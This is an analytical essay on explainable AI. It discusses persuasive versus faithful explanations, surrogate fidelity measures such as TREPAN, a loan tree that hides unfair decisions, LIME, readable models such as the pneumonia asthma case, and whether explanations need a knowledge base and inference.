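Her main argument is that researchers could drift towards persuasion without meaning to. They usually design explanation methods to produce simple explanations, but judge the methods by how well people understand or trust the results. People understand and trust a model more easily if it matches what they already expect. If those expectations are wrong, past some point an explanation scores better by matching them, even if this makes it less faithful to the model.

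In the pneumonia example, one method's explanations might include the strange result that asthma lowered the risk, while another's left it out. Doctors could well rate the second method's explanations more highly. Its inventors would then publish their results, and other researchers would copy the method without knowing that it had succeeded by omitting the strange result. Herman calls the human characteristics behind this effect *implicit human cognitive bias*. Some of these characteristics may be common to all users, so testing a method on more people would not necessarily expose the problem.

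Herman did not test this argument, and it applies more to some user studies than to others. When users rate their trust or satisfaction, they can easily favor an explanation because it agrees with them. A flattering explanation is much less likely to pass a test in which people have to predict the model's outputs, including its mistakes. For example, a doctor who has never heard about the asthma effect will mispredict the model's outputs for patients with asthma.

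### Simple explanations and belief

Psychologists have found some of the tendencies that Herman's argument requires. According to Weld and Bansal, Tania Lombrozo found that people prefer explanations that are simple, general and consistent with their beliefs. People even preferred a one-part explanation to a two-part explanation that was more likely to be true. A method that wins users' approval with brief explanations may therefore steer them away from more probable ones.

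Weld and Bansal report Derek Koehler's finding that merely presenting an explanation for a claim makes people think the claim is more likely to be true. The effect is stronger if the explanation takes the same form as earlier ones. This is a problem for a reasoner whose explanations all take the same form, since users might believe its conclusions partly because the form is familiar.

*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a much larger experiment on AI advice with similar results. Bansal and colleagues studied more than 1,500 participants and found that people who received an explanation with each of the AI's recommendations were more likely to accept the recommendations, even when they were wrong.

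Weld and Bansal ask whether an explanation system should exploit these human weaknesses or protect people from them. Most users would presumably choose protection, but a developer who selects methods by how often users accept the advice will end up exploiting the weaknesses.

### Herman's two remedies

Herman's first proposal is to produce the explanation in two steps. The developer begins with a fully descriptive explanation, simplified only enough to put it in terms that people can interpret, and then adapts it to the user. For example, a standard algorithm might produce a decision tree of depth 40, so a case may have to pass through 40 questions. The developer could then remove everything below depth 10.

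A program can score the long tree against the model automatically, without expensive tests on people. The developer can also compare the two trees to see how much fidelity the cut loses. Herman lists no disadvantages of this approach, but the cut can hide a bias from the user. If the question about asthma comes at depth 15, the cut removes it, and the doctor who receives the short tree will not know about the bias, although someone who checks the long tree can still find it.

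Her other proposal is to include the user's expectations openly in the objective, the quantity that the developer minimizes when fitting the explanation. As an example, she introduces *user conviction*, C, a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly users trust their own judgment over the explanation. The extra term is:

C × Σ (user's expectation − explanation's prediction)²

The sum covers all cases. The term is large when the explanation differs a lot from what the user expects and the user has strong convictions.

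Suppose the model gives an asthma patient a 10 per cent risk of dying, while the doctor expects 30 per cent. The developer measures fidelity by the squared difference from the model, adds Herman's term, and can choose any figure for the explanation. If C is 0, the best figure is the model's own 10 per cent. If C is 1, it is 20 per cent, halfway between the model and the doctor. The explanation then overstates the model's estimate by 10 percentage points, but anyone who knows C can tell how far the doctor's opinion has moved the figure.

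This method makes the amount of persuasion visible and adjustable, but does not remove it. Herman admits several limitations. Any relevant human characteristic that the developer forgets to include will continue to bias the explanation unnoticed, and different applications may require different characteristics. Finding out what a user knows takes considerable resources, and the result will be incomplete. Optimizing for several goals at once is also difficult, so the explanation may fit badly.

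The second of these drawbacks is relevant to the claim that explanations need a knowledge base. Facts about the domain would not be enough for Herman's method, because it needs a record of what the user believes, including the user's mistakes.

### Can one explanation be neutral between users?

If understanding depends on the user, an understandable explanation apparently has to be shaped for someone, so one possible conclusion is that no explanation can be neutral. In Weld and Bansal's example, a system has identified a bird in a photograph as an indigo bunting. Someone who wonders why it was not a chickadee needs to hear about the colour blue, while someone who wonders why it was not a pair of jeans needs to hear about the wings and beak. The same explanation would answer one of them better than the other.

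Doran and colleagues think it may be desirable for a system to simplify its explanations as doctors do, by working with a patient's incomplete and partly inaccurate ideas or by leaving out worrying details that do not affect the treatment. Herman would call these explanations persuasive. Doran and colleagues' proposal to remove the analyst's influence on explanations therefore still allows the user to influence them.

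The other answer is that explanations can differ in what they include and still be neutral about the model. A doctor gives a patient and a colleague different accounts of the same diagnosis, but nothing the patient hears should contradict what the colleague hears. Herman's two-step method could work this way if the developer derived each user's version from a single descriptive explanation. Weld and Bansal similarly suggest interactive explanations, which let users ask for more detail until they are satisfied.

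This second answer is more convincing, but consistency alone isn't enough. "She is at low risk because she is young" is consistent with the full explanation of the pneumonia model, but it misleads the doctor about how asthma affects the model's prediction. An explanation adapted for a particular user also has to keep whatever would change that user's decision. An administrator counting beds may not need to know about the asthma effect, but a doctor deciding whether to send a young asthmatic home does.

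## Fidelity to the model against comprehensibility to the user

Anyone who shortens an explanation to suit a user needs to know how far the short version has moved from the model. For a surrogate model, such as a decision tree fitted to a neural network's outputs, there is a simple measure. The developer runs both on the same inputs and counts how often they agree:

fidelity = number of inputs on which surrogate and model give the same output ÷ number of inputs tested

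A surrogate that agrees with the model on 90 of 100 inputs has a fidelity of 0.9. This measure suits models that sort cases into categories, such as "approve" and "refuse". If the model outputs a number, developers usually measure how far the surrogate's output is from the model's on average.

A surrogate's fidelity is how often its output matches the model's, while its accuracy is how often its output matches the truth. Suppose a bank's neural network refuses an applicant who would have repaid her loan. A surrogate that approves her is right about her but unfaithful to the network. *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?* treats accuracy as the key measure for developers who want to replace the black box with a readable model, and mentions several cases where extracted rules did better than the original network on new data. But if the bank keeps using the network,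 a rule that corrects the network's mistakes is a poor explanation of it.

Plausibility, or how convincing people find an explanation, differs from both fidelity and comprehensibility. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the example of a program that learns to write explanations by imitating human-written ones. Its explanations may well sound convincing, but nothing guarantees that they match what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because explanations can have legal consequences.

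One definition of faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, which is a stricter standard than agreement between outputs. Consider a network that learned to add on a clock face using a Fourier transform. If it has learned this perfectly, the instruction "add the numbers and subtract 12 if the total is more than 12" predicts all its outputs and has a fidelity of 1. But a user who took the instruction as a description of the mechanism would be mistaken, and the fidelity score wouldn't reveal the mistake.

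### How TREPAN turns a network into a tree

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) describes TREPAN, an early program that builds a surrogate with fidelity as its explicit target. TREPAN doesn't need access to the network's weights, only the training data and a way to run new cases through the network, so it could also explain other kinds of opaque model.

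TREPAN starts by replacing the correct answers in the training data with the network's answers, because the tree has to copy the network's mistakes too. It then looks for the question that best separates the cases the network puts in different classes. Ordinary tree-building programs run short of data as the tree grows, because each question divides the cases into smaller groups. Questions near the bottom may be based on only a few cases.

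TREPAN solves this by generating more cases. If a branch contains only applicants with low incomes and no missed payments, it generates random applicants who fit that description and has the network classify them. In Craven and Shavlik's tests, it considered at least 1,000 cases before choosing each question. But it models each input separately, so unless the branch's conditions rule it out, it can generate a 19-year-old who has been in the same job for 30 years. The tree may then partly describe how the network treats people who could not exist.

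The questions can also be compound. After finding the best single question, TREPAN tries adding conditions to make an "m-of-n" test, such as "does the applicant meet at least two of these three conditions: a steady job, a home of her own, no missed payments?" Such a test can replace several ordinary questions, which makes the tree smaller but each step harder to read. According to *A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022), these tests also make the method harder to apply to problems with many inputs.

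TREPAN decides where to extend the tree by scoring each unfinished branch:

score = share of all cases that reach the branch × (1 − fidelity on those cases)

The score estimates how much fidelity the tree could gain by extending a branch. For example, if 30 per cent of cases reach a branch and the tree has a fidelity of 0.9 on them, the score is 0.03. If 2 per cent of cases reach another branch and the tree disagrees with the model on all of them, the score is 0.02, so TREPAN extends the larger branch first. The tree may reach its size limit before TREPAN extends the smaller one.

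A branch ends when TREPAN is confident that nearly all the cases that reach it get the same answer from the network. In the tests, this meant less than a 5 per cent chance that the share was below 95 per cent. The developer can also limit the size of the whole tree to keep it readable, and Craven and Shavlik allowed 15 questions. They tried TREPAN on four tasks, with these average results:

| Task | Network's accuracy | Tree's accuracy | Tree's fidelity | Questions in the tree |
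|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 11.8 |
| Recognizing promoters (DNA sequences that help switch genes on) | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 9.2 |
| Recognizing DNA that codes for proteins | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 10.0 |
| Telling the party of members of Congress from their votes | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 11.2 |

In the promoter task, the tree gave the correct answer more often than it agreed with the network. There were only two possible answers, so whenever the tree and the network disagreed, one of them was right. It follows from the figures that the tree was right and the network wrong in nearly 6 per cent of cases. These cases make the tree a better predictor but a worse explanation of the network.

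Craven and Shavlik considered comprehensibility "problematic to measure", so they used the size of the trees instead of testing whether people understood them. By that standard TREPAN did very well on protein-coding DNA. Its tree had ten questions, while trees from a standard program that learned directly from the data had an average of 155. But the ten questions contained 36 separate conditions in total, and nobody checked whether a biologist could use them to predict the network's outputs.

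### How a simple explanation can hide unfair decisions

An invented example shows what a single fidelity score can conceal. A bank's model has decided on 1,000 loan applications, and a developer explains it with a tree that has three questions and four leaves, which are the endpoints where it gives an answer. The questions are about income, debts and missed payments. The tree agrees with the model about 860 applicants, so its fidelity is 0.86. Of the 140 disagreements, 90 concern the 150 applicants from one district:

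| Applicants | Number | Tree and model agree | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the district | 150 | 60 | 0.40 |
| From elsewhere | 850 | 800 | 0.94 |
| All | 1,000 | 860 | 0.86 |

Suppose that in all 90 cases the model refused someone the tree would approve. The model has learned to count living in the district against applicants, but the tree does not mention the district. An auditor reading the tree would see three reasonable questions and might conclude that the bank treats everyone alike. If most people in the district belong to one ethnic group, she would have missed what may be serious discrimination.

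The limit of four leaves keeps the district out of the tree. Suppose the model and the tree both refused another 40 of the district's applicants and both approved the remaining 20. The developer could add a question at the top that sends everyone from the district straight to "refuse". This would correct 90 errors and create 20 new ones, raising the fidelity to 0.93. But a tree with four leaves can have only three questions, so the question about the district would have to replace one of the others. If that lowered the fidelity, the most faithful tree of this size would leave the district out. That tree would be a descriptive explanation in Herman's terms, but it would still hide the unfair cases.

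Calculating fidelity separately for each group would expose the problem, but only if someone thought to check that group and the bank had recorded who belonged to it. The overall score can also be misleading because a tree can score well without explaining anything. If a model refuses 80 per cent of applicants, a tree that refuses everyone has a fidelity of 0.80.

A formal guarantee about the overall score does not solve this either. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) presents TREPAC, a later program that also builds a tree by querying a model. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning the tree's error is very likely to be below a chosen limit. TREPAC uses PAC theory to estimate how many examples and queries it needs. But this guarantee covers the average over all cases, so a limit of 15 per cent would allow all 140 errors in the loan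 example, wherever they fell.

### Why short explanations leave something out

Weld and Bansal argue that ease of understanding and faithfulness almost always conflict. A complete trace of how a network with millions of units reached its prediction would be far too complex to understand, and any simplification gives up some faithfulness.

If loan applicants differ only in ten yes-or-no facts, there are 1,024 possible applicants. A model could approve or refuse each of them, so there are 2 to the power of 1,024 possible models, a number with 309 digits. But questions about these facts can form at most 80,000 different four-leaf trees, so only a minute fraction of the possible models have a tree that matches them exactly. Real models are much more regular than an arbitrary list of approvals and refusals, so a small tree can often come close.

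Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, puts this in general terms using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something. Rao proves that an explanation with clearly lower complexity than the model must differ from it on at least one input. If the two agreed on every input, the explanation's program would also compute the model's outputs, so the model would have a program shorter than its own shortest program, which is impossible.

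The theorem holds, but little follows from it about any particular explanation. An explanation that is wrong about one possible applicant in a million satisfies it, even if that person never applies for a loan. No general method exists for calculating Kolmogorov complexity, so a developer also can't use the theorem to find out how long an exact explanation of her model would have to be.

A model with many parameters can also have a short exact explanation, because the theorem is about what the model computes. The clock-face network has far more parameters than the instruction "add the numbers and subtract 12 if the total is more than 12" has words, but if the network never makes a mistake, the instruction matches all its outputs.

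Rao concludes that no system of regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error. This goes beyond what the theorem supports, since a difference on one input may well be negligible. For a given model, however, some combinations of brevity and fidelity are impossible, so a regulator who demands both a tree of at most 15 questions and a fidelity of 0.99 may be asking for a tree that does not exist.

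Rao also calculates how large an explanation becomes under one method, which works if the model's output changes only gradually as its inputs change. The developer divides the range of each input into intervals and gives a single answer for each combination of intervals. With ten intervals per input, three inputs produce 1,000 combinations and ten inputs produce 10 billion. The method soon becomes unusable as inputs are added, but another kind of explanation may be much shorter.

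These results bear on whether explanations need a knowledge base, because Kolmogorov complexity counts everything needed to compute the outputs, including the definitions of terms, while an explanation can leave out definitions the reader already knows. "The model refuses anyone who is overextended" is a short explanation for a loan officer, but a customer may need a paragraph on what "overextended" means. Shared background knowledge can therefore shorten an explanation without reducing its fidelity. This works only if the model treats overextended applicants alike. If it doesn't, using the concept makes the explanation simpler but less faithful.

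### Explaining one decision at a time

A developer can also keep an explanation short by covering fewer cases. Weld and Bansal compare a local explanation, which covers a single case, to a doctor giving the reasons for one patient's diagnosis without trying to pass on all her medical knowledge. Rao shows that, for a given length, the best local explanation never has a larger worst-case error than the best explanation of the whole model, because the local one has to match the model on fewer inputs.

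To explain why the bank refused an applicant, LIME would invent many similar applicants, have the bank's model decide on each, and give more weight to those who resemble her most. It then fits a simple model, such as a linear one, to these decisions. The simple model may describe the bank's model badly as a whole, but it is meant to be accurate for people like her.

In the loan example, LIME might well detect the effect of the address, which the tree had missed. Some of the invented applicants would have the same finances as the refused woman but a different address, and the model would approve them. But she would see only her own explanation, and the pattern would be visible only to someone who compared the explanations of many applicants.

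LIME also depends on the developer to choose the terms of the explanation. To explain image classifiers, its inventors used a separate program to divide each photograph into regions, because single pixels mean nothing to users. That program chose the regions without regard to how the classifier made its decision. If the developer had left the district out of the terms for the loan model, no explanation could have mentioned it. Weld and Bansal note that LIME has no formal guarantees, although studies found that it helped people judge which of several classifiers would work best on new data.

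Weld and Bansal illustrate their own proposal, interactive explanations, with an imaginary conversation about a program that tells dogs from fish:

- The program correctly classifies a photograph as a fish, and the user asks why.
- The explanation makes her suspect that the program is relying on the background.
- She asks which training images influenced the decision most, and sees sea anemones in them, but also clownfish.
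- She removes the background from the photograph and submits it again to see whether the answer changes.

Each explanation in such a conversation can be short because the user decides what comes next. She could also restrict the explanation to one group of people, which would have exposed the problem in the loan example. But she would first have to suspect the district, and the tree gave her no reason to. An applicant with one afternoon to prepare an appeal is also much less able to investigate than a professional auditor.

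### Models that people can read from the start

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. If an explanation matched the black box perfectly, it could replace the black box. Otherwise, the explanation is wrong about some cases, and a user who sees only the explanation cannot tell which ones. A readable model avoids this problem because the model itself is the explanation.

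The obvious objection is that readable models may make worse predictions. Rudin disputes this for data that consist of meaningful factors, such as a patient's age and medical history. The pneumonia model that counted asthma in a patient's favour gives her some support. It was a generalized additive model with pairwise terms, which calculates its output as follows:

output = constant + one term for each factor + one term for each pair of factors

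Each term for a single factor is a curve that a doctor can look at. The curve for age was low and flat for young patients, rose quickly after 67, jumped at 86 and dropped after 100. Weld and Bansal suggest that doctors may treat patients in their late eighties less aggressively and those who reach 100 more aggressively. Terms for pairs of factors show how the effect of one varies with the other, such as the effect of cancer at different ages. According to Weld and Bansal, Caruana and colleagues found that such models performed about as well as neural networks when the number of meaningful factors was moderate.

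Readable models are also easier to correct, as in the asthma case. If a doctor edits a surrogate instead, the original model does not change, and Weld and Bansal doubt there will ever be a general method for transferring such edits to it.

But a readable model becomes hard to read when it has many factors. The model that scored child abuse reports in Colorado had 461 inputs and no pairwise terms. A term for every pair of inputs would have added 106,030 graphs to inspect. Images, audio and text can have millions of inputs, and Weld and Bansal reported in 2018 that readable models performed much worse than neural networks on such data. Using a readable model there may mean accepting more wrong predictions. Rudin's case is therefore strongest for decisions about loans, bail or treatment that rest on a table of facts about a person.

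### Reasoning separately from the model

In 1992, Michael Wick and William Thompson deliberately accepted lower fidelity in explanations of expert systems. A trace of an expert system's reasoning helped the engineers who maintained the system much more than the people who consulted it. Wick and Thompson argued that a good explanation often has to reorganize the reasoning and add information that supports the result. They therefore treated explanation as a problem in its own right and used a separate line of reasoning, with its own domain knowledge, to lead the user to the conclusion.

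People do this too. A mechanic may find a fault after an hour of wrong guesses and then explain it to the customer in three logical steps. The customer learns why the diagnosis makes sense but not how the mechanic arrived at it. This does little harm if the steps are true and the customer only wants to know what is wrong with the car, but it would mislead someone who wanted to judge the mechanic's skill.

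The truly explainable system that Doran and colleagues proposed 25 years later has a similar structure, but its explanations are harder to check. Anyone who doubted a reconstructed explanation of an expert system could still look at the trace. A neural network has no trace that people can read, so they can check a separately reasoned explanation only by comparing it with the network's behaviour. If a reasoner explains that a photograph shows a factory because it contains machines, a developer could turn this into a rule, show the network many photographs with and without machines, and calculate the rule's fidelity.

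### The "epistemic double bind"

People may prefer an explanation even if nobody has checked whether it is faithful. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, 2026), a study of programs that detect fake product reviews, is a recent example. The researchers interviewed ten online shoppers about how they spot fakes and wrote the answers into instructions for ChatGPT, which then classified each review and explained its classification in the shoppers' terms. For comparison, the study used a different classifier with a method that coloured the words in the review by how much they had influenced the result.

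Naveed and colleagues then asked 166 people to compare both explanations for six reviews. On a scale from −2 (word colouring much better) to +2 (written explanation much better), ratings averaged 1.31 for understandability, 1.22 for trust and 1.04 for persuasiveness. Participants also found the written explanations less demanding.

The study is good evidence about which explanations people like, but weak evidence that they understood them. Ratings for understandability and satisfaction had a correlation of 0.99, so participants were probably giving the same overall judgment on both scales. No measure required them to predict what either classifier would do with a new review. The two kinds of explanation also came from different classifiers, so the study did not compare two explanations of the same model.

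Naveed and colleagues did not measure faithfulness. They wrote their instructions to reproduce how shoppers reason, not how ChatGPT had reached its verdict, and asked for a "convincing" explanation. One explanation called it a contradiction that the reviewer had bought the product for a daughter's Christmas and a son's birthday, although a parent could easily have done both. The shoppers' rules were unreliable too. One shopper had believed that fake reviews were long and polished, but changed their mind after seeing the classifications. An explanation that repeats such a belief will sound right to people who share it.

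Naveed and colleagues call the conflict between faithful and understandable explanations an "epistemic double bind". A developer can offer an explanation that is faithful to the model but meaningless to users, or one that users find helpful but whose connection to the model is uncertain. Naveed and colleagues reject the idea that this is an ordinary trade-off, because the two kinds of explanation have to meet different standards. The first must account for what the system did, and the second must help a person judge the review.

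Their experiment does not show that developers always face this dilemma, since it did not test whether an explanation could meet both standards. Some evidence suggests that the two can go together. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found that when language models wrote explanations, the more plausible ones tended to be more faithful. But a language model, not people, judged the plausibility, and the paper urges caution because the sample was small.

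Naveed and colleagues propose testing explanations for both "model-fit" and "world-fit". An explanation has model-fit if it lets users understand and check how the system decided, and world-fit if it ties the decision to evidence they can assess for themselves. The loan tree would do well on world-fit, since income, debts and missed payments are sensible grounds for refusing a loan. Only a model-fit test that examined the district separately would reveal the tree's failure there.

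## The argument that explanations need a knowledge base and inference

An explanation can connect a model's decision with the world only if it contains facts about the world, and a learned system's parameters do not state any. Doran and colleagues want a knowledge base to supply these facts and a reasoner to link them to the decision. Their argument takes up about a page, and they do not number its steps, but it comes down to this:

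1. To explain a decision is to give a line of reasoning that leads from understandable features of the input to the output.
2. A readable model does not contain this line of reasoning, and neither do the words or pictures that some systems emit with their output. Something has to supply the relations between the features.
3. If a person supplies them, the explanation varies with what that person knows.
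4. A reasoner with a knowledge base derives the same explanation whoever asks.

Therefore, an explanation that is both understandable and unbiased needs a knowledge base and inference.

Most of this argument closely follows the paper's wording. Doran and colleagues say that the rules in a decision tree show how a model decides but not why, and they call it "dangerous" to leave explanations to analysts, who may arrive at different ones. They never state that a reasoner would give everyone the same explanation, but their proposal would solve the problem only if it did. Their conclusion is more cautious than the one above, since they write only that truly explainable AI "should" integrate reasoning.

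### The factory photograph, step by step

The proposal is to add a reasoner to a system that already emits symbols along with its output. Doran and colleagues illustrate it with a photograph of objects often seen in a factory, but they do not say what the knowledge base would contain. With invented details, it could work like this:

1. The learned system classifies the photograph as a factory.
2. It also emits symbols for the objects it has detected: "conveyor belt", "robot arm" and "hard hat".
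3. The reasoner looks up these symbols in a knowledge base about workplaces. According to the knowledge base, conveyor belts and robot arms are production machinery, hard hats are protective clothing, and any place that contains both is a factory.
4. The reasoner applies these statements to the symbols and derives that the photograph shows a factory, which matches the system's output.
5. The user receives the output and the derivation together.

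One statement in this knowledge base is false, because a trade fair for factory equipment also contains machinery and hard hats. Factories do contain production machinery and protective clothing, but this implies only that the photograph might show a factory.

Abduction is reasoning from an observation to something that would explain it. According to Iser (2024), in *Automated Explanation Selection for Scientific Discovery*, AI researchers often treat it as choosing the best explanation from a fixed list, which requires criteria for what counts as best. For example, a designer might tell the reasoner to prefer common places to rare ones, and it would then choose the factory over the trade fair. Doran and colleagues speak of a "logical deduction", which would not need such criteria, but a knowledge base of only true statements would probably seldom allow such a deduction for a photograph.

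### Explaining without a derivation

Many useful answers contain no line of reasoning. Weld and Bansal call a model intelligible to the degree that a user can predict how changing an input will change the output, and can reliably adjust that response. One of their examples is a program that classifies a text as positive or negative by combining a weight for each word. If the word "dreadful" has a large negative weight, a user can tell how leaving it out would have affected the output without deriving the whole output, which may depend on thousands of other words.

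Similarly, a bank could tell a rejected applicant that it would have approved her if she had missed one fewer payment. She can use this information without being told why missed payments matter.

Doran and colleagues could reply that she has learned how the model behaves but not why. She doesn't know whether missed payments predict loan default or whether the bank's old records were faulty. That is a fair point, but it shows only that some questions need a line of reasoning. An applicant who wants to know what to change before she applies again can learn that from how the model behaves.

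A valid derivation can also fail to explain. Besold and Uckelman note that mathematicians can prove the Axiom of Choice from Zorn's Lemma and vice versa, but which one seems to explain the other depends partly on which a person learned first. They also point out that in a long chain of explanations, each step may explain the next without the first explaining the last. In a chain of implications, however long, the first step always implies the last.

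They raise these points against the philosopher Robert Nozick, who treated explanation as a fixed relation that does not depend on who is asking. A reasoner that gives everyone the same derivation fits Nozick's view better than theirs.

### What the doctors added to the pneumonia model

The pneumonia model that associated asthma with a lower risk of death is the best test of whether a model that people can read directly needs further knowledge.

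Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, trace the case to a mid-1990s project that aimed to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, scoring 0.86 on one data set against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple model with one weight for each factor. The score is the probability that a model predicts a higher risk for a randomly chosen patient who died than for a randomly chosen survivor.

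Another program in the project learned readable rules, including one that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. This pattern arose because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care. Sending them home because a model predicted low risk would have deprived them of that care.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it, for example by removing asthma from the data and retraining the networks, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else might need correcting. Perhaps pregnant women had also received prompt treatment, in which case a network might recommend sending them home too. The project used logistic regression instead, where anyone could find and change the weight for asthma.

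Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate readable model on data from 14,199 pneumonia patients. Its graphs again showed that asthma lowered the predicted risk. They also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered it, which the earlier project had not recognized. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients received earlier and more aggressive care, but recommend investigating this before changing the model.

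Doran and colleagues are right that the readable model left something out. Its graph showed that asthma lowered the predicted risk, but not that this was medically absurd or that intensive care was the reason. People supplied both facts from their own knowledge. Caruana and colleagues say that such models are not causal and that human experts have to infer the underlying causes.

However, a doctor who asks "why?" may want to know why the model gave an asthmatic a low risk, which the graphs answer completely. Or she may want to know why asthmatics in the data were less likely to die, which requires knowledge of how hospitals treated them. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* uses the term "model explanations" for explanations that also cover how a model came from its training data and background knowledge, and finds that researchers have largely forgotten them. The argument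 for a knowledge base is much stronger for questions about the data than for questions about the model.

Even then, the knowledge base might not contain the answer. A medical ontology could well state that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, and a reasoner could usefully flag that the model conflicts with this. But the pattern arose because hospitals sent asthmatics to intensive care. A reasoner could find this cause only if someone had recorded the practice before anyone knew that it mattered.

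Some researchers would say the asthma rule was an explanation before any doctor saw it. *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (2025), a review of methods for extracting symbolic knowledge from learned systems and adding it to them, counts extracting rules from a model as explaining it, because the rules are easier to interpret than the model. On this view, an explanation has to make the model readable but doesn't have to justify what the model has learned.

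### When explanations differ

Experiments with data scientists have shown that people draw different conclusions from the same charts. Experts have also interpreted the pneumonia model's graph for age differently. The graph shows the risk dropping after 100, which Weld and Bansal thought might be due to more aggressive treatment. Caruana and colleagues suspect the drop is not real, because the data included very few patients aged 95 or older. They are also unsure about the jump at 86, which may be an accident of how the model fitted the data.

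They suggest training the model on a different sample of patients to find out. If the jump disappears, there is probably nothing about 86-year-olds to explain. This test requires no knowledge base, and its result does not depend on which explanation the analyst prefers.

Researchers can also test rival explanations of a network's internal workings. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes a cycle in which researchers divide a network into parts, propose what each part does and check the proposal against the network's behaviour. For example, they can remove or replace the activity of one part and see whether the output changes as predicted. If it doesn't, they revise the proposal.

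Tests like these can rule out explanations, but several may remain. The tests also require access to the model or its data, which a loan applicant does not have. If the bank gave her a derivation from a published knowledge base, she could at least check its premises.

Some variation between explanations is desirable because users need different things. Chari and colleagues point out that a physician may ask about the biological mechanisms behind an unusual treatment recommendation, while a hospital administrator may ask whether the same recommendation is unfair. But Doran and colleagues object to variation that comes from the person giving the explanation, and this example does not justify that kind.

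But that person's knowledge can also be a safeguard. Doran and colleagues themselves write in the same paper that present systems "fortunately" leave users to judge whether a recommendation is ethical and fair, so that a person can stop a bad one. The people who recognized the asthma rule as dangerous made this kind of judgment. Doctors might be less likely to notice such a problem if a reasoner gave them a finished explanation.

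### Whether the same answer is a neutral one

A reasoner that applies the same rules to the same statements will produce the same explanation for everyone. But if the knowledge base contains the statement that asthma protects people from pneumonia, every doctor will receive the same false explanation.

Someone also has to choose the knowledge base, the symbols and the criteria for selecting a derivation. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (2025) argues that developers build into their methods their own assumptions about what counts as a valid explanation. It calls these assumptions "not harmless" and finds that seemingly small technical changes to a method can correspond to important differences in its assumptions. A reasoner may therefore remove the influence of the analyst who explains a case but increase that of the developer, whose choices affect every case. But critics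 can read a published knowledge base and dispute a particular statement, while an analyst's assumptions often go unstated.

The symbols may also stand for something other than what their names suggest. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, discuss a driving system that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. Because both require the same action, the network may learn to represent pedestrians as red lights. When a pedestrian steps into the road, the system infers that it must stop because there is a red light and cars must stop at red lights. The action is right and the derivation is valid, but the explanation is false. The mistake becomes dangerous if developers reuse these symbols in an emergency vehicle, which may cross red lights but still has to stop for pedestrians.

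Marra and colleagues give an even simpler example. A network receives images of three handwritten digits and is trained only on the rule that the first two add up to the third. It can satisfy this rule by reading every digit as 0, because 0 + 0 = 0. A reasoner that receives only the symbols cannot detect the error.

### From one way to the only way

Even if all four premises were true, they would show only that a reasoner with a knowledge base is one way to make explanations independent of the analyst. To conclude that such explanations *need* a knowledge base and inference, Doran and colleagues would also have to show that no other method can do this.

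Iser describes another method, in which programs translate some learned models exactly into logic and derive explanations from the translation. One kind of explanation is a sufficient reason, a smallest set of input features that guarantees the output whatever the other features are. For example, a program might prove that a bank's model refuses every applicant with two missed payments and an income below $20,000, whatever else is on the form. Other programs find the smallest set of features an applicant would have to change to get a different decision.

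These programs use inference but need no knowledge about banking. If the criteria for choosing an explanation are fixed, they give everyone the same one. Unlike the factory derivation, that explanation is also certain to be true of the model. Iser therefore rejects agreement with background knowledge as a test of such explanations. If an exact explanation conflicts with medical knowledge, so does the model. An explanation that reported the asthma effect would fail the test because it was accurate.

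The method has limits. A single prediction can have exponentially many explanations, so someone still has to choose the criteria for selecting among them. The computations are also difficult. Efficient programs exist for models that combine many decision trees, but for large neural networks Iser describes an approach that first fits a surrogate model, so the proof covers the surrogate rather than the network.

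The features must also mean something to the user. A sufficient reason for the factory photograph could be a list of thousands of pixels, which would be exact but useless to the user. An explanation in terms of machines and workplaces needs a source for those concepts, so the case for a knowledge base is stronger for photographs than for loan applications, whose features users already understand.

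People can also standardize explanations without a reasoner. A hospital could give its analysts a handbook listing which factors to report and what to write about each. Two analysts who followed it closely would write much the same explanation.

Someone who thinks explanations need a knowledge base might object that the handbook *is* a knowledge base and that the analysts do the inference by hand. The claim is plausible on this reading, but it means only that people must fix the relations between features in advance and keep them open to inspection. The argument does not show that explanations need a formal ontology and an automated reasoner.

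### The argument from human explanation

Bennetot and colleagues defend the combination of neural networks and knowledge bases on different grounds. They start from Miller's finding that good explanations are contrastive, causal and selective, and argue that symbols suit all three requirements:

- *Contrastive*: a system with established rules can refer to them to explain why it made one decision rather than another.
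- *Causal*: neural networks process data as quantities, while an ontology lets a system express it in qualitative terms that can include causal links.
- *Selective*: it is easier to pick out the main causes of a decision in a symbolic system than in a network.

They add that a good explanation has to change the user's mental picture of the world, which itself makes use of symbols.

These are reasons to use symbols, but they do not show that other explanations are inadequate. A readable model can support contrastive explanations without a knowledge base. Weld and Bansal note that a model that decides between two outcomes, like the one for pneumonia, gives the user only one alternative to ask about.

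An ontology doesn't automatically contain causes. For example, "Every mother is a parent" is a valid statement in an ontology, but it doesn't describe a cause. Someone has to add the causal links, and the learned system may not have used them.

Expressing an explanation in symbols does not automatically select what is relevant. *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (2026) argues that symbolic explanations have to separate the essential logical steps from distracting details, much as a heat map marks some pixels as relevant and the rest as irrelevant, and proposes using abstraction to do this.

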